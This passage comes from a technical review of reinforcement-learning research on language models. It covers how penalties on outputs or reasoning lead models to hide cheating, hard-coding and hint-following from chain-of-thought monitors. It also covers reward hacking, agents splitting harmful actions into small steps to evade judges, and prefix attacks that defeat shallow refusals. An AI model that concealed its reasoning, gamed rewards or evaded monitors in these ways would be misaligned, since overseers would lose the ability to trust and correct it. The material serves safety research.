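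The monitor's restricted view made this kind of concealment easier, since a monitor that sees the model's actions can easily spot simple cheating such as editing a test. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, but they expect that difficulty to shrink as models improve.

### Rewards that conflict

The penalised model could still earn more by cheating than by failing, as long as its reasoning didn't mention the cheating. Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind developed a framework for predicting when this happens. A reward on the reasoning conflicts with a reward on the output if reasoning that scores well can't describe the computation that earns the output reward.

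A reward for writing the reasoning in capital letters does not conflict with the output reward, because the model can still describe a cheat in capitals. A reward for sound mathematical steps supports the output reward, since sound steps help produce the right answer. In tests on code with hidden flaws and on tracking coin flips, conflicting rewards made the reasoning much less useful to monitors, while the other kinds left it informative. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment.

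The output reward therefore needs attention first. If hard-coded dates still pass the tests, penalising the plan leaves the incentive to hard-code in place. Hidden tests that hard-coding can't pass would remove that incentive and make a penalty on the reasoning less risky. But developers can check whether the tests reward a fault only if they already know about the fault.

Some trainers directly reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes training on prompts with an added influence, such as a hint, that favours a particular answer. One judge checks whether the final answer matches the one the influence favours. Another reads only the reasoning and checks whether it cites the influence and commits to that answer. The reward is +4 if both verdicts are yes, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. A model therefore gets 0 for ignoring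 a misleading hint and +4 for following it and crediting it in the reasoning, so the reward encourages following hints as well as disclosing them.

### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't fully protect it. Baker and colleagues suspected that pressure on outputs could also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Drori and colleagues showed that it does in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), and identified two ways it happens. This effect, called feedback spillover, is a change in a model's reasoning caused by rewards or penalties computed only on its final output.

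Let c be the reasoning, o the output, T(o) the task reward and P(o) the penalty. The trainer maximises the average of T(o) − P(o). The probability of the full text is π(c | x) × π(o | x, c), so the penalty contributes two terms to the policy gradient:

− E[ P(o) ∇ log π(o | x, c) ] − E[ P(o) ∇ log π(c | x) ]

The first term makes penalised outputs less likely after a given piece of reasoning. The second, which works through later tokens' dependence on earlier ones, makes the reasoning that came before those outputs less likely. This second term is present in any algorithm that gives all tokens the same advantage. For example, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) presents a GRPO-style update in which a score based only on the output multiplies the gradient of every reasoning token.

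In the coding example, suppose every attempt hard-codes the dates and passes the tests, which earns 1 point, but loses that point if its report mentions the hard-coding. Half of the attempts include the plan to hard-code in their reasoning. The report mentions the hard-coding in 60% of these attempts and 10% of the others, so the average reward is 0.4 with the plan and 0.9 without it. The overall mean is 0.65, so the average advantage is −0.25 for reasoning that includes the plan and +0.25 for reasoning that leaves it out. Training therefore makes the model less likely to include the plan in its reasoning, even though the penalty depends only on the report.

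The first term can also affect the reasoning, because its gradient changes weights that the model uses to write both its reasoning and its outputs. An update that makes a phrase less likely in outputs can therefore make it less likely in the reasoning too. Under the small-update approximation that Cheng and colleagues used to study GRPO, this effect should be strongest when the same words appear in similar contexts.

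### Separate models and reward targeting

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each route. To deal with the shared weights, they used one model to write the reasoning and another to read it and write the output. This arrangement, which they call "mind and face", follows a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo. The first gradient term then updates only the output model, but the second would still train the reasoning model to write whatever leads to unpenalised outputs.

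Their other remedy, reward targeting, removes that second term. The update becomes

E[ (T(o) − P(o)) ∇ log π(o | x, c) ] + E[ T(o) ∇ log π(c | x) ]

The output tokens still receive both the task reward and the penalty, but the reasoning tokens receive only the task reward. In the coding example, every attempt passes the tests, so the reasoning tokens have an advantage of 0 whether or not they state the plan. The judge and its scores are the same as before.

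Neither remedy closes both routes. Reward targeting alone uses one model, so the penalty can still affect the reasoning through the shared weights. Splitting the work between two models removes the shared weights, but an ordinary reward still applies the penalty to the reasoning. Using both remedies requires training and running two models and keeping the task reward and the penalty as separate numbers. The reasoning model also gets no direct training in how to help the output model avoid the penalty, which matters if a good output needs careful planning.

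### Results on three tasks

The researchers tested the remedies on three tasks and averaged each result over ten runs. In the terminal task, the model submitted its answer to a program that checked it. The correct answer was random and stored in that program, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it there. In the question-answering task, the correct answer was also random, but the prompt included a hint that revealed it.

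| Task and model | Penalised in the output | Effect of the penalty on the reasoning | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle, Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier" or, in other runs, talk of reading the checking program | Fewer mentions of reading the answer, though the model nearly always submitted the right one | No spillover, and a high training reward |
| Factoring a polynomial's derivative, Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | The expanded derivative mostly returned, with the same training reward |
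| Questions with hints, Qwen3-4B | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions about as common as without a penalty, but a training reward close to zero |

The remedies worked well on the first two tasks and badly on the third. On the third task, each remedy on its own also kept the hint visible in the reasoning, but somewhat reduced training reward. The abstract of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports improvements in both monitorability and task performance, which holds for two of the three tasks. Training reward combines the task score with the output penalty, so a value near zero could mean that the model stopped answering correctly, kept mentioning the hint in its output, or both.

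The polynomial task is weaker evidence of concealment than the other two. The penalty targeted a step in the working, the expanded derivative, and the model could learn to factor the derivative without writing out the expanded form. A reader pointed out that if the expanded derivative is missing from the reasoning, the penalised behaviour hasn't occurred. The researchers agreed, and now present this task as a case where a penalty on outputs greatly changed the model's reasoning, rather than as obfuscation. On the terminal and hint tasks, the behaviour continued and only the mentions of it became rarer.

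Developers can look for the same pattern in their own training runs by measuring the behaviour without relying on the reasoning. If the behaviour continues at the same rate while a monitor reading the reasoning detects it less often, the reasoning has become less useful as evidence. If the behaviour and the detections both fall, the penalty may have worked as intended.

### Easy tasks and transfer

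Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to an earlier version of the work, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (Marks, Drori and colleagues, 2025). He noted that the cheating was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning, and that training on a single task lets a model learn habits specific to that task. The researchers accepted these caveats but added that they hadn't had to search for the effect. The first thing they tried was penalising the phrases "detector" and "ground truth" in outputs, and this could make both phrases almost vanish from the reasoning.

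The experiments also included a broader penalty, in which a language model judged whether the output mentioned reading the checking program. Over 10,000 training episodes, this penalty lowered the rate of correct submissions by 11 percentage points, which suggested that spillover might come at the expense of performance. But a single run of 40,000 episodes reached an 87% success rate, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, while the judge's score for such mentions in the reasoning fell to 0.05. One longer run is not conclusive, but it gives little reason to expect spillover to fade with more training.

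Experiments in 2026 addressed the worry about single tasks by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's own opinion. The models were rewarded for following this information despite being told to ignore it. Each run trained on three of four such datasets and tested on the fourth. A penalty for revealing the influence applied either to the reasoning or to a summary written after it.

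Both kinds of penalty led to concealment on the unseen dataset, where the models kept following the leaked information but seldom mentioned it in their reasoning. Concealment also occurred on a medical test unlike anything in training. One model trained with the summary penalty endorsed a user's unsafe treatment for a burn and didn't attribute the choice to the user's opinion in its reasoning.

It is less clear how reliably this happens, because the published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs. When the researchers rewrote the questions to put the leaked information in ordinary prose, the concealment Qwen3-8B had learned from the reasoning penalty carried over to two of the four held-out datasets. The experiments also don't answer Shah's first objection, because none of the tasks required written reasoning to exploit the leak.

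### When the task reward itself is wrong

Reasoning can also be unreliable evidence when no penalty discourages models from being open. Yan and Hewitt trained each of three models twice on each of three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a reward for the wrong behaviour. The wrong behaviours were exceeding a word limit, preferring Gemini's answers to equally good ones from Claude, and writing code that passed some tests but failed others. Models trained on the wrong rewards showed the wrong behaviour in 87% of test cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct rewards.

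A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which the wrongly rewarded models misbehaved. On the word-limit task, outputs could be three times the permitted length even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Yan and Hewitt argue that the models mainly reason about what the prompt asks for, while training changes what they write afterwards. Reward targeting can't fix this, because it keeps the task reward, which is at fault here.

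Their own remedy adds the missing information to the prompt. A language model reads attempts that earned different rewards and describes what seems to earn a higher reward. Training with that description in the prompt raised two measures of monitorability by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points. The models then often stated the misplaced goal outright in their reasoning. This makes the misbehaviour easier to detect, but the developer still has to correct the reward.

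### What the laboratories report

Shah and Farquhar describe a "tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is worth preserving, but they don't state whether Google trains on Gemini's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI is "fairly confident" the model's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning. The reasoning was still substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models, mostly because it was shorter and often left out the evidence a monitor needs. The model could also do much more without written reasoning, and it had more control over what its reasoning contained. OpenAI was still investigating why the model had more control, so the result isn't evidence for spillover in particular. It does show that reasoning can become less revealing even when the developer doesn't score it.

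Keeping the reasoning out of the reward has also proved difficult in practice. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found that some of its graders also had access to reasoning they were meant to ignore. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

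OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm, because access to the reasoning didn't measurably change the grader's scores and the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed but pointed out that these tests could miss rare effects. If the model had mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader had marked down only those, training could have removed the mentions without changing the averages. The reviewer put the chance of such suppression at perhaps 3%, and thought spillover from ordinary training on outputs could plausibly matter more than the accident.

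This complicates proposals to ban training on the reasoning. The opening post of *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, proposes judging models by test results instead. Laboratories would use a model internally only if it failed to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers tried to bring out its full ability. The test would count damage from any source, including spillover. One reply objects that the results would arrive after the laboratory had paid for the training run, when the pressure to interpret them favourably would be strongest, and that the test would cover only the kinds of misconduct its designers had thought of. The reply suggests combining the test with restrictions that apply before training begins.

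## Scoring agents by turn or by whole trajectory

When an agent works on a task over many turns, a score on the final result applies to every earlier message and tool call. Zhang puts typical runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, with 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens in total. Under GRPO with one score per trajectory, every token the agent wrote gets the same advantage. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong file at turn 3, makes no mistakes in the next 60 turns, and then fails because the file is missing. Those 60 turns get the same negative advantage as the deletion.

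In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often scoring a whole run mislabels its steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Early in training, about 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress towards the goal, and about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not. Comparing runs cancels some of these errors, as it does for sentences within one answer. But agents' runs soon diverge because different actions bring back different tool outputs, so the runs share less text over which errors can cancel.

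### Comparing actions taken from the same state

The cheapest way to find the turns that mattered uses only the runs the trainer has already sampled. Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) looks for states that several runs reached and compares what the agent did next. Each action gets a return:

return = λ^(turns left in the run) × final reward

GiGPO sets the discount λ slightly below 1, so a quicker success gives a higher return. An action's advantage is its return minus the mean return from that state, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. GiGPO adds this to the usual trajectory advantage.

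Suppose three runs reach the same state, with the date parser open and two tests failing. With λ = 0.95, the action taken there gets a return of 0.90 in a run that succeeds 2 turns later, 0.60 in one that succeeds 10 turns later, and 0 in one that fails. The actions' advantages are about +1.07, +0.26 and −1.33.

A state that occurs only once has nothing to be compared with. The return also depends on how the run ended, so a good action loses credit if the agent makes a mistake later. GraphGPO, from Cheng, He and colleagues, addresses this by merging all the runs into one map of states and scoring each action by how close to the goal it leads. If a failed run includes a shortcut to a state from which another run succeeded, the shortcut still gets credit.

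Both methods need to recognise when two states are the same, which is easy in a simulated house but hard on the open web. Matching text is not always enough to establish this. Zhang shows that when part of the environment is hidden, two environments can produce identical logs even though the same action helps in one and hurts in the other.

### Scoring progress at each tool call

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score every tool call without needing states to recur. They trained agents to answer questions by searching for documents and reading them. Ideally, a tool call's score would be the change it makes to the agent's chance of success. That is expensive to measure, so TRACE uses a proxy, which is how predictable the correct answer has become to a frozen copy of the original model:

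1. At the start of the run and after each tool result, the frozen model reads the transcript so far and computes the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens.
2. The trainer reverses the sign and adds a small constant. The result is the remaining gap, which shrinks as the answer becomes more predictable.
3. The tool call's credit is log(gap before / gap after).

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. One that changes nothing gets 0, and one that makes the answer less predictable gets negative credit. The ratio matters because equal gains in log-probability can represent very different amounts of progress. In one pair of calls, the average log-probability rose from −5.12 to −1.57 and from −10.66 to −7.11. Both gained about 3.55, but the first received a credit of 1.18 and the second 0.41, because the first closed a much larger share of its gap.

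These credits add up to a total that depends only on the first and last gaps, so redundant searches can't increase it. In practice, each call receives a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, because a search may only list pages and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. With this averaging, the guarantee against redundant searches no longer holds exactly. The trainer then adds a fraction of the credit to the trajectory advantage.

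In one successful run, the agent made little progress for several turns until a reworded search returned a company's former name, which was the answer. That search received 5.44, most of the run's credit. In a failed run, the agent searched an incomplete page for a surname, found no match and wrongly concluded that none of the people in question had that name. The search received −4.05, although it was a sensible check and the error was in how the agent interpreted the result. Penalising the search could teach an agent to avoid checks that may find nothing.

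The proxy also rewards any route to the answer, permitted or not. If a coding agent opened a forbidden file containing the expected outputs, the correct answer would become much more predictable, and that tool call might earn more credit than any other in the run.

### Replaying the run from chosen points

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measure the chance of success directly, but at only two points in a run. Their method, PROVER, applies to groups in which some runs succeeded, but fewer than half:

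1. A language model acting as a judge reads one successful run and searches the failed ones for the difficulties they met. It then picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
2. The trainer restores the environment to its state just before those turns and lets the agent finish the task eight times. It does the same from just after them.
3. The difference between the two success rates is the estimated credit. If it is positive, the trainer adds it to the advantage of every token the agent wrote in those turns.

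If the agent succeeds in three of eight attempts from the earlier point and seven of eight from the later one, the credit is 0.5. The judge only chooses where to measure the success rate, so text that influences the judge gets no credit unless that rate also rises.

Success rates estimated from eight attempts are very noisy. If a turn had no effect and the true success rate were 50% at both points, the later point would still do better by chance about 40% of the time. Because PROVER ignores negative differences, such turns would get an average bonus of about 0.1. A good judge reduces the problem by proposing fewer of them. On a search task, 62.5% of the main judge's choices had a positive measured effect, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen segments.

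PROVER also needs an environment that the trainer can rewind. This is possible in a simulator, but not when the agent takes irreversible actions such as sending an email. Zhang adds that feeding the same text back to a model may not restore the exact state of the model or its environment, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure the resulting noise.

### Gains and computing costs

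The table shows average scores. Jung and colleagues tested household tasks, online shopping and search questions, while Tao and colleagues used four web-research benchmarks.

| Tasks and model | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE | PROVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, shopping and search, Qwen3.5-2B | 54.1% | 55.5% | – | 59.4% |
| Household, shopping and search, Qwen3.5-4B | 60.1% | 59.9% | – | 64.4% |
| Web research, Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 26.5% | 34.0% | – |
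| Web research, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.5% | 29.7% | 38.1% | – |

GiGPO needs no extra runs or models, but its benefit depends on the task. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success on household tasks from 93.8% to 97.0%, but did worse than GRPO on web research. A likely reason is that states recur often in the household simulator and rarely on the web.

TRACE needs the frozen model to process each run's transcript again, but it needs no new attempts at the task. Its results depend on how heavily it weights turn credit and how many later turns it spreads that credit over. On one benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% with outcome rewards alone and 35.6% with TRACE's best setting. The heaviest turn weight tested gave 31.1%, and spreading credit over too many later turns gave 28.9%, which is worse than outcome rewards alone.

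PROVER made the agent generate 2.4% to 16.8% more tokens than GRPO and cost 4 to 11 US cents per update in judge fees. Time per update rose from 3.4 to 3.7 minutes on household tasks and from 1.4 to 2.3 minutes on search. When Jung and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO the same number of extra runs, its averages fell slightly, to 53.6% and 59.8%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gains.

A method that uses a language model's verdict on each action directly as credit averaged 54.3% and 62.3%, below PROVER at both sizes. This supports checking a model's verdicts against real outcomes when the aim is to complete tasks. But the averages come from three evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

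### How averaging changes the balance

Even with one score per trajectory, the trainer must choose how to average over runs of different lengths. Take a 4-turn success with an advantage of +1 and a 16-turn failure with an advantage of −1. Averaged by trajectory, they cancel to 0. Averaged by turn, they give

(4 × 1 − 16 × 1) / 20 = −0.6

Averaging by turn or token gives a run that is four times as long four times the weight. If failed runs tend to be longer, this tilts the update towards penalties, including penalties for actions that had nothing to do with the failure.

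*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined this effect in an agent that solved maths problems by writing and running code. The algorithm already corrected for the number of turns by counting each run's reward once per turn when computing advantages. In the example above, this changes the advantages to +2 and −0.5, so the 4 successful turns balance the 16 failed ones.

But this balance holds for turns and not for the tokens inside tool calls. Suppose every turn has 500 tokens, of which tool calls take up 50 in the successful run and 100 in the failed one. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, the credit for tool calls is

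(4 × 50 × 2 − 16 × 100 × 0.5) / 10,000 = −0.04

Averaging by trajectory instead gives each run equal weight. Tool calls make up 10% of the successful run and 20% of the failed one, so their credit is

(0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 2 = +0.05

The runs and advantages are the same, but the total credit for using tools has the opposite sign.

The study compared the two averages on 500 batches from one training run of Qwen2.5-3B. Total credit for tool calls was negative in 80.8% of batches with token averaging and in 8.2% with trajectory averaging. Validation accuracy peaked at 39.0% and later fell to 26.6%, below the 35% of a comparison model trained without tools. The agent kept using tools about as often, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% in the first 200 updates to 48.4% in the remaining 300.

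Retries made the imbalance worse. By the end of training, the agent made another tool call 89.4% of the time after a failed first call, compared with 11.9% after a successful one. Runs with failed calls therefore grew longer. If the final answer was wrong, the penalty also covered every attempt to recover, including those that worked. Because the study calculated both averages on the same batches, the comparison doesn't show whether trajectory averaging would have prevented the decline.

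The study's own remedy raises the advantages of all tool calls for a prompt by the same amount until their mean is no longer negative. Together with two other changes, this increased the 3-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 39.9% to 43.5%. In safety training, however, if runs failed because the agent used a tool without permission, the shift would cancel part of a deserved penalty. Developers who use the shift should therefore apply safety penalties after it.

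Averaging over a whole trajectory makes the penalty for a harmful action smaller when the agent takes more turns, just as averaging over an answer's length weakens penalties in long reports. To avoid this, a developer could average the outcome score by trajectory and the penalties for harmful actions by action.

### Harm in a single action

GiGPO, TRACE and PROVER are all designed to identify actions that lead towards success. An action can lead towards success without being allowed, so safety needs a separate judgement of each turn. When the harm lies in one action, such as deleting a database or sending private data to a stranger, a judge can label that action directly. It is difficult to get labels that reflect what made the action unsafe rather than just which tool it used.

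Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, generate such labels by giving the same run several different continuations:

1. A language model plans a task with one designated unsafe action, and a simulator plays it out.
2. The generator keeps everything before that action and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it recognises the risk and completes the task in a safer way.
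3. The generator also writes a separate harmless run that uses the same tools, so that a model can't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.
4. Every action receives a safe or unsafe label with an explanation, and automatic checks discard inconsistent groups.

The safe and unsafe branches have the same history up to the decision, so the labels depend on what the agent does there.

Zheng and colleagues used this data to train a guard, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that checks each tool call before it runs. On two benchmarks of agents under attack, the guard lowered the average attack success rate by 77.3% relative to no guard, while the agents' performance on legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 points. The guard blocked too many safe actions after supervised fine-tuning, so during reinforcement learning the researchers gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, it judged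 less accurately. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this improved performance on legitimate tasks by up to 6.7 points and raised attack success by only 0.3 points. The guard's accuracy was 95.7% on one set of single actions and 73.8% on another.

A guard blocks a harmful action but leaves the agent just as likely to attempt it. To change the agent, a trainer could penalise the tokens of each flagged tool call, or use the safe and unsafe branches as preference pairs for DPO. DPO would then apply only from the risky decision onwards. The guard's results don't show how well either method would work. The branches are synthetic, and Mask-DPO did much worse when trained on another model's answers, which suggests that an agent may learn less from text it wouldn't have written itself.

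Any such penalty has to depend on the tool call, not only on the message around it. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can write a refusal and still issue the forbidden call. Some agents judge an act harmful and do it anyway.

False alarms add up over turns as they do over sentences. If a guard has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless action, 47% of harmless 64-turn runs will contain at least one flag. This is a reason to penalise the flagged turn rather than the whole run.

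### Harm spread over several steps

Other harms are visible only across several steps. Dai and colleagues describe an attacker who has an agent write small, harmless-looking functions and later asks it to combine them into a destructive command. An agent could also spread harm across steps without an attacker. If a judge penalises any single export of more than 100 customer records, an agent that exports 90 records in each of 20 turns gets no penalty for exporting 1,800 in total.

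The judge therefore needs to see the whole history, but its score can still apply to one turn. One way to do this is to rate the total harm after each turn and penalise only the increase:

penalty for turn t = harm of the first t turns − harm of the first t − 1 turns

This is the same subtraction Wu and colleagues used to reward sentences for low toxicity. If the rating stays at 0 for three turns, rises to 0.1 at the fourth and reaches 1 at the fifth, the last two turns get penalties of 0.1 and 0.9. The penalties always add up to the harm of the whole run, so the agent can't lower the total by dividing the harm into smaller pieces. But most of the penalty falls on the turn that makes the harm visible, and much earlier turns that prepared it may get none.

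Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, add timing to the labels. For every unsafe run in their training data, they record the first step at which the risk is visible, the step at which the agent breaks the rules and the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. They use these labels to train a guard that can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. The table shows the guard's reward for each choice.

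| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk visible yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The step that breaks a rule, if later steps could still be stopped in time | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule broken, harm still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A single reward for the whole run would penalise a guard's ten correct decisions if it missed a violation at the eleventh step. Gu, Gao and colleagues instead compare each decision only with other decisions the guard made about the same action after the same history. They also give safe steps and steps that need intervention equal total weight, because safe steps would otherwise dominate training.

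Across five benchmarks, the guard scored 53.0 on Youden's J, which is the percentage of unsafe cases caught minus the percentage of safe cases wrongly flagged. The best comparable open-source guard scored 46.2. A score of 53 could mean catching 70% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagging 17% of safe ones, so training penalties based on these verdicts would include many mistakes.

### Rewarding approval instead of later results

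Penalties work only if the judge recognises the harm. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", tries to remove the incentive for harmful multi-step plans, including ones the overseer wouldn't understand.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

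The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training accounts for the action's later effects only through this estimate, because later results never change the score of an earlier action.

Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests in the first turn and the code in the second, and earns 1 point if the code passes. The code passes 60% of the time when the tests are thorough and 95% of the time when they check almost nothing. Training on the trajectory score therefore teaches the agent to write weak tests. Under MONA, the first turn is scored only by the overseer's approval, perhaps 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for weak ones. The pass or fail result affects only the second turn's score, so the agent no longer gains by making its later work easier.

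This prevents multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. *MONA* argues that the agent also has no reason to learn opaque strategies, since they bring no extra approval or reward and probably have drawbacks. For example, it would gain nothing by hiding a note in a file to help its later turns cheat.

The agent can still hack within a single step, by hard-coding the expected outputs in the second turn or writing tests in the first that only look thorough. *MONA* presents this as a worthwhile tradeoff because single-step hacks are easier to address. To penalise the hard-coding, for instance, the judge only has to recognise it in the code.

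*MONA* describes approval as a kind of reward shaping. The potential-based shaping described earlier would leave writing weak tests as the best strategy, but MONA can change which policy is best because it doesn't add later rewards to earlier turns.

The separation is easy to undo by accident. If overseers know how a run ended when they rate its first turn, they may give higher ratings to turns that led to success, which would again reward weak tests. PROVER would also reward weak tests, because it would measure a higher success rate after them. To keep the separation, a trainer using GRPO would also have to compare alternative first turns by their own scores instead of comparing whole runs. Even then, the same weights produce every turn, so training on later turns could affect earlier ones, much as penalties on outputs can affect the reasoning.

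MONA would probably produce less capable agents than ordinary reinforcement learning. If an odd-looking test catches a serious bug 30 turns later, ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce writing that test, but MONA would do so only if the overseer saw its value in advance. The loss should be greatest on tasks where trial and error finds strategies that people don't anticipate, and smallest where a competent reviewer can recognise a good step. Approving each turn also takes more work, since eight runs of 64 turns need 512 ratings, while an outcome reward needs eight. Using a language model as the overseer would reduce the human effort, but the agent could then learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

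*MONA* treats the balance between approval and optimisation as adjustable. For example, a trainer could credit each action with rewards from the next five turns. The agent would regain some ability to learn from results, but also the incentive to use any hack that fits within five turns.

### Combining turn and trajectory scores

A developer can keep the task outcome as a trajectory score and add separate turn scores for progress and harm:

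advantage of turn t = trajectory advantage + w × progress credit − λ × added harm

This formula is a proposal that combines parts researchers have tested separately. TRACE's results suggest keeping w moderate, so that progress credit never outweighs the outcome. The harm penalty, by contrast, has to outweigh anything the agent could gain from the harmful action. If the harm rating is simply a detector's yes-or-no verdict on that action, this requires

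λ > gain in success rate / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose that reading a forbidden file raises the agent's chance of success from 30% to 90%, and that the detector flags 80% of such reads and 5% of permitted actions. If a success is worth 1 point, the penalty for a flag has to exceed 0.8 points to deter the read, which is the 0.6 gain in success rate divided by the 0.75 difference in flag rates. If the trainer divides outcome scores by the group's standard deviation, the only success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, and a penalty of 0.8 would be far too small.

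Some turns let the agent influence its later grading, for example by writing its own tests or editing logs. For those turns, the overseer's approval should replace the trajectory advantage, and the progress credit must not depend on later results.

A trajectory score is failing if ordinary, useful actions get worse as training continues. In the tool-use study, the clearest sign was that a shrinking share of tool calls ran successfully. Tracking only how often the model used tools would have missed this, because that rate stayed stable. Developers can catch the problem earlier by logging the total credit for each type of action, such as running tests or opening files. If the total for a useful action stays negative, they should check run lengths and the averaging rule before concluding that the action is harmful.

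A progress score, like a reward for reasoning steps, is failing if it rises while task success doesn't. A harm penalty may be failing if the judge flags fewer turns but reviewers who read whole runs find as much harm as before, because the agent may have learned to spread the harm out or hide it from the judge. High approval scores with poor results can mean either that the overseer lacks foresight or that the agent has learned to look good. Reviewers who know how the runs ended can examine the approved steps to find out which, as long as their findings don't become rewards for those same steps.

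## Why safety training mostly changes the opening tokens

Safety training can apply a score to every token of a response and still change the model's next-token probabilities mainly in the first few tokens. Token depth is how far into a response these changes extend, and it is small in many models that reliably refuse harmful requests.

### The refusal opening

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mostly changes the opening tokens. They tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The safety-trained versions almost always refused. Llama's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

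The researchers then supplied the first words of a refusal to the base models, which had no safety training. The table shows how often the completed answers were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models could already finish a refusal once it had begun. Safety training could therefore get them to pass an ordinary refusal test by changing only the opening words of their responses.

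To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran the base model and the safety-trained model over the same answer and computed, at each position t,

KL at position t = Σ π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) × log [π(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, π is the safety-trained model and π₀ the base model. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models predicted its next words in much the same way.

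The researchers also ran a prefix attack, in which the tester writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. As they supplied more tokens, the attack's success rate against safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

### The profile in newer models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2025) reports a similar profile in Llama 3.1 8B, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the response and about 0.5 later on. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 1.8 corresponds to raising a token's probability from 17% to 100%, and 0.5 corresponds to raising it from 50% to about 95% when there are only two options. The predictions for later tokens had therefore changed considerably, though less than those for the first ones.

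That later change gave little protection. When Bach and colleagues supplied long harmful openings, the attack success rate was 90.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 85.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and 96.1% for Qwen3 8B, but 23.0% for the older Llama 2 7B. These are small open models, so the results don't show how deep safety training goes in the largest models of 2026.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured where refusing and complying diverge by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that had a safety instruction in its prompt. On 500 harmful examples, the divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about 30. It was also large at certain tokens wherever they occurred, such as "Sure", "Here" and the markers that begin a title. Both copies had the same training, so the early peak partly reflects where a refusal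 normally begins.

The shallow profile has at least one clear exception. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with separate rewards for assessing the request, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and being useful. The models' divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts.

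This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a shallow profile. But the training began with fine-tuning on a fixed response pattern, in which the model assesses the request, identifies and justifies the concern, refuses and offers an alternative. Learning a new way of writing raises KL divergence wherever the model uses it, so the profile alone doesn't show that the model would switch to refusing after a harmful opening written by someone else.

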